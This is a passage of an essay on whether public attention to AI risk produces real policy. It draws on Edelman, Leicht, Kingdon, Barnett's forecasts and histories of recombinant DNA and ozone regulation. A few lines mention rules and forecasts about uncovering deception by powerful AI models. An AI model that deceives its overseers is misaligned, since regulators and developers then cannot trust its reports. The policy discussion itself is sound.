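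One of his examples was gas and electricity prices. If private companies raised their rates every year or two without supervision, he thought, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people object. He said laws against air and water pollution similarly gave worried people a sense of victory, although it was often unclear whether the laws provided the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters.

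Edelman didn't think officials had to be cynical for this to happen. Officials want reassurance too, and he thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them. He also didn't think all policy was symbolic. People who ask for a traffic light, for example, know whether they got one. Symbols matter most when the public is anxious and a policy's effects are hard to see.

AI safety meets both conditions. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and hardly any of them could tell whether a developer had tested a model properly. A hearing, an international declaration or a new safety body could therefore reassure many people even if it had no effect on the models.

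Edelman's account suggests some questions for telling a symbolic measure from a real one:

- Does it require anyone to do something they weren't already going to do?
- Can someone outside the company check whether they have done it?
- Does a company that fails to comply lose anything it cares about, such as money or permission to release a model?
- Do the people in charge have the staff, budget and legal powers for the job they have announced?
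- Has the measure ever changed a decision?

A government might respond to a frightening news story by creating an AI safety board. The board is mostly symbolic if it just meets four times a year to publish principles that every large developer already follows. It helps society prepare if it can demand developers' test results and has delayed a release because of what it found, even if few voters have heard of it. A new board won't have changed any decisions in its first month, so at that stage it is better judged by its powers and staffing.

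Opposition from the regulated industry may be another sign that a measure is more than symbolic. In Econlib's *A must read* (2010), the economist Arnold Kling used Edelman's ideas to argue that Elizabeth Warren's role in a new consumer finance agency would give the public symbolic reassurance while the banks kept the real benefits. A reader replied that financial companies would have no reason to fight Warren if she were only a symbol. The agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, went on to win billions of dollars in relief for consumers, which gives the reader's objection some support. But industry opposition is only a rough guide, because a company may fight a useless rule because it is expensive, or accept a useful one because its competitors have to follow it too.

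A symbolic response may also be only the first response. Kersh and Morone observe that policymakers usually start with whatever meets the least resistance, which tends to be exhortation and symbols, and that stronger action becomes possible if the publicity continues. For example, the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit had no legal force, but Britain launched its safety institute at around the same time.

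Some evidence also suggests that the reassurance hasn't worked on Americans. By September 2026 they had seen more than three years of hearings, summits and voluntary promises about AI, and most were still uneasy about its pace. Perhaps even more would have been uneasy without the hearings, but people who mistook these symbols for protection should be calmer. Edelman's mechanism may become more dangerous if Congress passes a weak law with an impressive name.

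### Attention does harm

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that people who want good AI policy should often try to keep the issue out of the public eye. He thinks that once an issue is prominent, politicians use it to support the causes they already have. Anger about the economy, large technology companies or the Trump administration then gets directed at AI, whether or not AI had much to do with it. Leicht therefore disagrees with the many advocates who expect that, as AI becomes more important to voters, politicians will take more interest in it and follow public opinion on it.

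Leicht expects the strength of the backlash to depend on how convincingly politicians can link AI to an existing grievance and how strongly people feel about that grievance at the time. Neither has much to do with how dangerous the models are. If unemployment rises for unrelated reasons after job losses from AI have become a political issue, people will blame AI and demand action. If the economy does well, support for that action may collapse. He concludes that AI policy is volatile when AI is a prominent political issue.

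Leicht's main example is the support for AI safety from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known left-wing members of Congress. Some advocates count this as a success. Leicht thinks both politicians would have turned against AI companies anyway, because doing so fits their wider argument about corporate power. He considers their proposed bill badly designed and expects its fate to depend on what voters think of democratic socialism.

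Attention can divide an issue along party lines. Most voters can't assess a technical proposal, so they rely on cues from leaders they trust. A proposal that becomes known as one party's cause may lose the other party's voters even if its content doesn't change. On obesity, Kersh and Morone found that Republicans stressed individual responsibility while Democrats were more willing to blame the food industry, and that neither side had much reason to compromise. Many members of Congress held safe seats and had more to fear from a primary challenger than from the other party.

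AI has not yet become one party's cause, at least among politicians. Leicht also names the Republican senator Josh Hawley as a critic of AI companies. Division in one institution doesn't prevent action in others. During the tobacco fight, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, but Democrats held the attorney general's office in 30 states, and attorneys general brought the lawsuits that succeeded.

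Public attention also gives companies warning that regulation may be coming. Media coverage of obesity policy grew from fewer than a dozen stories in the last quarter of 1999 to more than 1,200 in the last quarter of 2002. Food companies responded by promoting exercise and better consumer information, and by resisting rules on their products. Kersh and Morone report that Congress's most prominent activity on obesity was an attempt to ban lawsuits against the food industry. The attempt failed, but by early 2005 fourteen states had passed such bans. In those states, food companies had more legal protection after the surge of concern about obesity than before it. In AI, both companies and supporters of regulation now have organisations that spend money on elections.

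However, companies would lobby against a costly rule even if no newspaper mentioned it, and the public would then be less likely to find out about the lobbying. Attention increases the pressure on both sides, and it isn't obvious in advance which side will gain more.

Lawmakers may also concentrate on the most visible problem. Leicht expects stories about job losses to spread easily, while the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons may attract little notice until something goes badly wrong. Child safety gets heavy coverage even where, in his view, the technical fixes are easy. A government could pass several popular AI laws and still be unprepared for the harms that would be hardest to reverse.

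That wouldn't make the popular laws mistakes. The visible harms are real, and investigating chatbots used by children can teach a regulator some of the skills it will need to investigate more dangerous systems, such as getting information out of developers and understanding how models fail. But it would be a problem if lawmakers thought these laws were enough to deal with those systems too.

The most serious version of this objection is that warning about AI can encourage people to build it. Someone who warns that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity is also telling people that it could become extremely powerful, and some of them will want to build it first. Something similar happened in 1939, when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and their warning helped start the American project that built one.

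Something similar happened with AI in 2015. That May, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between them. In December the two men helped to found OpenAI. Both were worried about the risk, and they responded by adding another competitor.

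The model of two rival states by Roussel and colleagues shows how a warning can backfire in this way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government rates the harm from losing control at 4 and the benefit of winning at 2. The ratio of harm to benefit is 2, above the threshold of 1.6, so the government would join a pause if its equally capable rival did too. Then it hears that superintelligence would be both more dangerous and more useful than it had thought, and changes its ratings to 6 and 5. The government is now more worried, but the ratio has fallen to 1.2, so it prefers to race whatever its rival does.

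It is less clear how much this argument counts against public attention. Altman's email was private, and DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, before the first peak in public attention to AI risk. A few rich or technically skilled people can start a laboratory, and they can hear warnings that the public doesn't. Keeping the subject out of the newspapers might therefore do little to slow the race while removing pressure to restrain it. Commercial success also attracts people to AI development, and ChatGPT's popularity probably brought in far more money than any warning did.

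Leicht thinks attention can sometimes help. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, have no chance without public pressure. Attention is also effective for stopping proposals. When some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws, a coalition that ranged from artists in Nashville to people worried about human extinction helped defeat the attempt. Its members could do this without agreeing on what AI laws should say, but they would have to agree to write one, and Leicht sees the coalition starting to split over that.

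Leicht would keep attention low for policies that he thinks have to be precise, including frontier safety rules and international treaties. He worries that a crude safety law could lead companies to keep their most powerful systems inside their own laboratories, where the public would have less influence over them. He acknowledges that someone who believes the current course almost certainly ends in disaster could accept everything he says about volatility and still prefer to gamble on public attention.

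The main objection to his advice is that quiet policymaking favours whoever is best organised. Edelman divided political actors into small groups with precise information and clear material interests, and a large unorganised public that responds to symbols. Econlib quotes him as saying that the most significant provisions of a regulatory law are "least widely publicized". AI companies are a good example of the first kind of group, and if nobody else is paying attention, they have the best chance of deciding what "precise" means.

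Leicht replies that the fight over AI differs from the one against tobacco companies because supporters of AI regulation already have money, good policy ideas and access to reasonable lawmakers. This may be true of professional advocates, but it's less true of the people who might lose their jobs or be harmed by a model's mistakes, and who don't meet with lawmakers. On the democratic objection, he says that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, and that voters can judge the results afterwards. He would give them until at least the next presidential election. That is reasonable if the mistake is a law that Congress can amend, but not if it leads to an irreversible accident.

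Leicht also wants supporters of regulation to use the prospect of public anger as leverage, because companies that refuse a moderate compromise now may face much harsher rules later. The threat works only if companies expect the anger, and they will have less reason to expect it if advocates follow his advice to keep the public quiet.

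## The case that attention helps only when workable plans are ready

Many political scientists think a burst of public attention leads to new policy only if someone has already prepared a workable proposal, because attention usually fades before anyone could write one. If they are right, the value of a peak in attention to AI risk depends mostly on work people did when attention was lower.

### Three streams and a window

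The political scientist John Kingdon developed this idea by observing how the US federal government made health and transport policy, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* recounts. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

1. Problems. These are conditions that people have come to think the government should deal with. A disaster can persuade them, and so can a sudden movement in a statistic. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that steady unemployment of 10% attracts little notice, while a jump from 6% to 10% does.
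2. Policies. These are the proposals that researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups pass around and criticise.
3. Politics. Elections, interest groups and the "national mood" affect what politicians are willing to do. By national mood Kingdon meant politicians' own sense of public opinion, which may differ from the polls.

Kingdon argued that policy proposals usually have to be developed before most people care about the problem, rather than after a government notices it and asks experts for options to choose from. Attention can jump to a new problem in days, but a major proposal takes much longer to develop. Its supporters have to show that it would work, bring down its cost, and get other specialists and enough politicians used to it. Kingdon called this "softening up".

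A policy window is the short period in which the three streams meet. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by an election or an annual budget, while others follow a disaster. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* lists Kingdon's reasons why windows close. The problem may seem to be fixed, the crisis may pass, an important official may leave, or people may decide that nothing is going to happen. A window can also close because no single proposal wins out, which is a particular danger for AI because people who want to regulate it want such different things.

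Kingdon used the term *policy entrepreneurs* for people who keep a proposal alive and push it when a window opens. He wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". For example, a former official might spend three years drafting rules for testing frontier models, revising them in response to objections, and then send them to a senator's office the morning after a serious accident.

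The senator's interest would still not make the rules law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes later research that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the first window, advocates attach a proposal to a problem and get a bill or a promise. In the second, they have to win a majority and get past anyone with a veto. Signé also cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster is more likely to open a window if people can see what caused the harm and organised groups are ready to campaign about it.

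Having a workable plan ready can also draw attention to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis note that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only once they know a solution exists. If so, Congress may hold more hearings on AI partly because it has more proposals to discuss.

### Long calm, then sudden change

Kingdon's account explains why policy changes better than it explains why policy usually changes so little. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this in 1993 with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy on a subject stays much the same for years or decades and then changes a great deal at once. During the calm, a small group has a "policy monopoly", controlling how people understand the issue and who gets a say in decisions. The monopoly breaks down when attention shifts and outsiders get access to the decision, sometimes by taking it to a different institution,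 such as a court.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, give the example of Social Security, the US public pension. Between 1939 and 1950, presidents asked Congress to expand it, commissions recommended reform, and members introduced many bills, including 54 in 1941. Congress made only two very minor changes. In August 1950, when plans for expansion had been available for about ten years, a new law raised benefits by 77% and extended them to far more people.

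Jones and colleagues express the idea in a simple equation:

*R = βS − C*

*S* is the strength of the signal that reaches an institution, *β* is the benefit of responding to each unit of signal, *C* is the effort needed to reach a decision, and *R* is the resulting change in policy. The institution does nothing until *βS* exceeds *C*, after which *R* equals *βS* − *C*. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. A rise in the signal from 10 to 40 changes nothing, but a further rise to 60 makes *R* 10. Attention to AI risk could therefore quadruple without any new law, and a smaller rise after that might bring one. A bill that experts have already drafted and debated should lower *C*, so less attention would be enough.

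The same paper measured how unevenly American policy changes. It calculated the kurtosis of yearly percentage changes across many topics, separately for news stories, hearings, laws and spending. Kurtosis is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with little in between. A normal bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

| Yearly change in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Presidential executive orders | 9.75 |
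| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 |
| Laws enacted | 23.81 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Spending authority granted by Congress | 85.29 |

Spending changed far more unevenly than news coverage did. Jones and colleagues think this is because agreeing on a budget is much harder than writing about a new subject. Baumgartner et al. (2009) studied several countries and found in each that kurtosis, a measure of this unevenness, was higher for institutions where decisions are harder to reach.

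The ranking isn't perfect. Hearings had higher kurtosis than laws, even though a hearing is easier to arrange than a law is to pass. Laws ranked higher under a second method in the 2003 paper. Kurtosis also depends heavily on a few extreme cases, and fads can produce the same pattern without any institutional obstacles.

The low figure for executive orders makes sense because a president can issue one alone. President Biden signed his AI order within a year of ChatGPT's release, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Congress would have taken longer to pass a law with the same contents, but Trump could not have revoked it by himself.

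### Plans without pressure

A good plan isn't enough either. Fehsenfeld (2021), in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy*, compared four attempts to get the US Congress to deal with long-term problems:

- The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously. Public pressure was so strong that the two parties competed to offer proposals.
- The Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010 passed with only three Republican votes in the Senate. The first Trump administration later weakened many of its provisions.
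- A 2009 bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits passed the House but never got a vote in the Senate. Most voters supported action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns.
- A campaign for more energy research had little public pressure behind it and asked for much less. Congress increased the annual budgets by 1.5% at a time when the Trump administration wanted to eliminate them.

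The emissions bill failed despite studies showing that it was technically feasible, while the Clean Air Act passed with flaws that its own supporters admitted. Being ready in Kingdon's sense seems to depend more on having a text that lawmakers can enact quickly than on having a proven design. Fehsenfeld recommends passing a law while both parties support it and fixing it later, as Congress did several times with the Clean Air Act.

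These are only four cases, all from one country, and he calls his conclusions tentative. But AI is in a similar position to climate change in 2009, when concern was widespread but salience was low.

### Barnett's forecast

The researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) thought governments would regulate AI without much prompting. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He expected AI's abilities to grow visibly over years, whereas many people who worried about AI had pictured it going from harmless to overwhelming too fast for society to react. He also thought that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and that they would naturally care about not being killed by AI. He pointed out that governments had begun to respond while AI was still fairly harmless.

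He therefore advised people to worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be any good. His cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. It barred people from bypassing copy protection even when they weren't infringing copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography.

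Barnett posted the essay on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order and on the day Britain's AI safety summit opened. Attention to AI risk was at a peak when he made his predictions, which makes them a useful test.

| Prediction | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years | Companies have released a long series of increasingly capable models | Right so far |
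| Fear of losing control of AI will grow | Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, though that question doesn't ask about control | Probably right |
| Superficial tests won't quickly reassure people | Most Americans are still uneasy after three years of summits and company promises | Right so far |
| Rules will become stricter and wider as AI improves | The European Union and California have binding rules, but Trump revoked Biden's order and federal policy moved towards deregulation | Mixed |
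| Governments will "overwhelmingly adopt reasonable-looking regulations" against the most salient risks | The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety | Wrong so far for the US government |
| A 60–90% chance that the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models before 2035 | California makes large developers report some cases of deception but doesn't require particular tests for it | Open |

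Barnett was mostly right about the technology and the public, but he underestimated how much a change of government could matter. AI became more capable and people stayed worried, but federal policy turned against regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a total reversal by the US government and a growing "regulatory chill" in the European Union. Kingdon's politics stream allows for such reversals, and Dodd-Frank's later history is an example of one. Barnett did say he was not especially optimistic about AI policy, and he gave no deadline for most of these predictions.

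His concern about quality has held up well. In early 2026, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a page on a play-money betting site, showed an 82% chance that the United States would adopt AI rules with some mechanism for uncovering deception before 2035. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 45% chance that the country would require accredited bodies to test certain AI systems for catastrophic risks by the same deadline. The questions cover different rules, so the difference doesn't directly measure quality, but forecasters seem to think some kind of rule is much more likely than compulsory inspection by qualified outsiders. Rules already in force can also have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and warns that incidents could go unreported.

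Barnett's advice to focus on quality assumed that regulation was coming anyway. That now looks doubtful in the United States, so someone may still have to build demand for it. Drafting good proposals is worthwhile either way, because it improves any law that is already coming and makes a law easier to pass if none is.

### The same shock in different places

If readiness matters as much as Kingdon's followers think, similar rises in attention should have different results in different places, depending on the proposals, expertise and agencies each place already has. Neither the argument for early debate nor the claim that attention fades implies this by itself.

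The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 offers a rough test, because governments had to react to the same product. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts how long they took. Italy acted after about 120 days, using existing powers under European data protection law. China enacted rules on generative AI after 258 days, building on earlier ones for algorithms and synthetic media. Biden's executive order took 334 days and relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. European negotiators settled the AI Act after 373 days, though they had been working on it since 2021.

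The post concludes that existing legal powers determine how fast a government responds. Its four cases fit that conclusion but can't establish it. All four governments responded, so the comparison leaves out any that had powers and didn't use them. The responses were also too different to compare on speed alone. Italy's regulator gave an order to one company about personal data, while the European Union wrote a law for 27 countries, which would take longer whatever powers already existed.

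The European Union's AI Act is an example of partial readiness. The original proposal of April 2021 had no provisions for general-purpose models, so it was not ready for ChatGPT. But the EU already had a bill under negotiation and people who knew the subject, so it was able to add a chapter on them. The US government had no comparable bill close to passing, so Biden had to rely on his existing powers.

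Attention can also have different effects within one country. Signé summarises research by Daniel Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media tended to come before attention from American policymakers when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. One explanation is that politicians respond to public concern when it matches priorities they already have. But Schiff's result is about what gets onto the agenda, and doesn't show that policymakers responded because a proposal was ready.

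Attention and regulation may still share a cause. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* also finds that AI regulatory events worldwide rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards, but its statistical tests couldn't determine whether public attention led to the regulation or both followed the technology.

### How to test readiness beforehand

The main objection to this approach is that it can explain any outcome after the event. If a law passes, a researcher can say that the window was open and the plan was ready, and if no law passes, that the plan wasn't ready. Cairney and Zahariadis acknowledge that critics find policy windows vague for this reason, and that researchers haven't fully worked out how to tell when one has opened.

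The remedy is to grade readiness before anyone knows the result. Commons Library reproduces a checklist of nine conditions for a successful policy campaign, which could be a starting point. Two of the nine, an open policy window and a mobilised public, would have to go. They measure attention, and the test needs to keep attention and readiness apart. Adapted to AI, the rest suggest questions like these:

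- Is there a complete legal text that its main supporters agree on?
- Does anyone know how to do what the text requires, such as testing a current model for a dangerous ability?
- Which agency would enforce it, and does that agency have the powers, staff and money?
- Do influential lawmakers from more than one party support it?
- Has anyone worked out what it would cost and who would pay?

Researchers could publish scores for several countries, or for several AI dangers within one country, and define success in advance. Success might mean a binding duty within two years of the next peak in news coverage, with an agency able to enforce it. If those with high scores then did no better than those with low scores after a similar rise in attention, that would be evidence against the theory.

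Scorers can apply a version of this test to past peaks in attention if they use only documents from before the peak. Italy would have scored well on the questions about powers and staff, since its data protection authority had both before ChatGPT existed. The European Union would have scored well on having a bill for AI in general, but badly on having one for general-purpose models. Those scores would have helped somewhat to predict what happened, but it's easier to choose the right questions now than it would have been in November 2022.

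### Four points in dispute

People who favour early debate, sceptics about attention, and those who stress ready plans disagree on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Did concern about earlier technologies lead to protection? The case for early debate gains if societies that began discussing a danger sooner also had safeguards sooner, before the worst harm. Sceptics gain if interest usually faded first, as Downs expected, or if protection came only after many people had been hurt. If equally alarming technologies had different outcomes, and the better outcomes came where someone already had a proposal or a capable agency, that favours the emphasis on ready plans.

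2. Does concern about AI become political demand? Early warnings look more valuable if worried people start naming AI unprompted, voting on it and supporting particular safeguards. Sceptics are right to doubt their value if the worry stays at the bottom of voters' priorities or turns into a partisan quarrel. Lawmakers might also pass a well-prepared measure that few voters had asked for, which would suggest that preparation can make up for weak demand.

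3. Does a peak in attention change policy? If binding laws tend to follow peaks, including in places that had prepared little, attention is doing much of the work. If bills multiply and then die as the news moves on, the sceptics have the better account. Supporters of Kingdon's theory should expect the successful measures to be mostly ones that somebody had drafted before the peak, and the bills of late 2026 are a chance to check.

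4. Do the resulting measures work, and do they keep pace with AI? Safeguards that pass realistic tests and grow stronger as models improve would support both early debate and Barnett's optimism. Agencies that publish principles without changing what any developer does would support Edelman's account of symbolic policy. If some measures work and others don't, and the ones that work come from institutions that already had technical staff and legal powers, preparation probably made the difference. Well-prepared institutions could still fall behind if AI improves faster than they can adapt.

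## Earlier technologies where concern was followed by protection

Concern about a new technology has sometimes led to working safeguards. Three of the best-known examples are gene splicing, the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the Year 2000 computer problem. Each time, experts raised the alarm early, people acted, and the worst of what the experts feared never happened. That could mean the safeguards worked or that there was little to fear. There is strong evidence that the safeguards worked for ozone, but much less for gene splicing and the computer problem.

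### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned him, worried that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread something that caused cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the riskiest part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson tells this story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, so he knew it well but wasn't a neutral observer.

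By June 1973 an enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from different organisms, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and his colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause to physicists asking one another in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

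In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant weakening the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped. On the last morning the participants agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards that depended on the risk. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause. The next day, 20 months after the vote in New Hampshire, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

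NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. They matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies.

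Most of the public attention came after the safeguards. In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special containment laboratory, and residents crowded into City Hall. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

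The council also appointed a review board of residents with no experience of biology research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. Cambridge Day describes how they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under conditions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that in February 1977 the council rejected a complete ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and made the board's recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* adds that even Vellucci voted for the final ordinance. The ordinance went further than the federal guidelines, for example by giving laboratory technicians a place on the committees that oversaw the research.

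Congress debated several bills and passed none of them. Biologists lobbied against them, and evidence was growing that the danger was smaller than people had feared. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists dismissed the idea that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could easily become a dangerous gut infection. NIH relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978. (The National Library of Medicine also states that no local controls became law, but Cambridge's ordinance shows otherwise.)

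This sequence doesn't fit the idea that public attention brings protection. A few dozen worried experts got the first federal rules adopted while most people had never heard of the subject. When the public became alarmed, it led to a city ordinance and several failed bills. The prospect of outside interference may have helped, though. On the third evening at Asilomar, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued and that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thought this made the participants more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

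Critics thought the scientists had kept the agenda too narrow. Berg chose the participants, who were nearly all molecular biologists. They mostly discussed whether a modified germ could escape and make someone ill. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technology alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

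A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it meant the other questions were still unsettled when they became urgent. Many researchers called for a new moratorium in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies.

The safeguards may also have prevented very little. By 1991, none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared, either because containment worked or because there had been little to contain. The period after 1978 is more informative because laboratories did far more recombinant DNA work under lighter rules, and the hazards still didn't appear. This suggests that the common experiments were never very dangerous.

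Fredrickson argued that it was unfair to use this hindsight against the participants, who had to decide without it. Their decision also placed a fairly small burden on research. The pause lasted about seven months, and the rules that replaced it became looser as evidence came in. Even so, Berg said in a March 1977 television interview, quoted by Distillations, that raising the alarm had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

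The response to recombinant DNA reached the "staffed capacity" step of the six-step scale, with expert committees at NIH and in the universities. The response is hard to place on the top step because nobody knows whether the containment rules ever stopped a real threat.

### The ozone layer

The alarm about ozone also began with scientists, but it concerned products that millions of people used. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Because a chlorine atom survives each reaction, it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.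 When the paper appeared, nobody had detected any loss of ozone from CFCs.

The United States acted on the theory anyway, starting with spray cans, the easiest use of CFCs to cut. Pumps and other propellants could replace CFCs in most of them, and many Americans stopped buying cans that contained CFCs. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate substances that could reasonably be expected to cause harm by damaging the ozone layer, without waiting for proof.

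Attention then faded, much as Downs would have predicted. Many people assumed that the aerosol ban had solved the problem, although other uses of CFCs kept growing. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. The Reagan administration let a plan to limit the other uses lapse, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped its search for substitutes.

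The 1977 law was still in force, however, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to use it. The settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate further. Diplomats also kept meeting during the lull, and in March 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to cooperate on research but didn't limit any chemical.

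Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. They could see the change because the survey had been measuring ozone there since 1957, long before anyone worried about CFCs. The "ozone hole" brought public attention back, and on 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

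The ozone hole surely made the Montreal Protocol talks more urgent, but they rested on a theory, a legal deadline and a convention that already existed. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had set the hole aside because scientists didn't yet know its cause. The measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing.

American CFC producers had opposed further regulation for years, but in 1986 DuPont and the main US trade group endorsed international limits. DuPont expected the EPA to act, and a treaty would bind its European competitors as well. Its chemists also knew of possible substitutes from earlier research. These would cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to develop them until governments restricted the cheaper product. The treaty could therefore be agreed before a substitute was ready, as long as producers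 had some confidence that they could make one, and it then gave them a market for it.

The original Montreal Protocol was fairly weak. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but chlorine in the stratosphere would still have kept rising. However, members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds every member without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Developing countries got more time, and money from a Multilateral Fund to help them comply. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

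Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone. In 2016 the members amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

The evidence that the treaty works is very good. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the hole. In 2022 an international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

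The size of the hole in any one year is a much poorer test of the treaty, because it can change sharply from one year to the next. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring.

Scientists can tell the difference because they understand the chemistry. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere and oceans, explains that an unusually strong ring of polar winds enlarged the 2026 ozone hole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying substances had still been at their 2000 peak. The treaty's full effect is greater than this, because without it the substances would have kept increasing after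 2000.

Monitoring has caught at least one serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had agreed to stop producing, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Few international agreements have better evidence that violations can be detected in time to stop them. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that two newer threats, space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

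### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, began when programmers stored years as two digits to save money, because computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explains that they expected owners to replace the machines long before the missing digits mattered. But many owners kept the old software. A pension program that took "00" to mean 1900 might have calculated that someone born in 1930 was minus 30 years old and stopped the payments.

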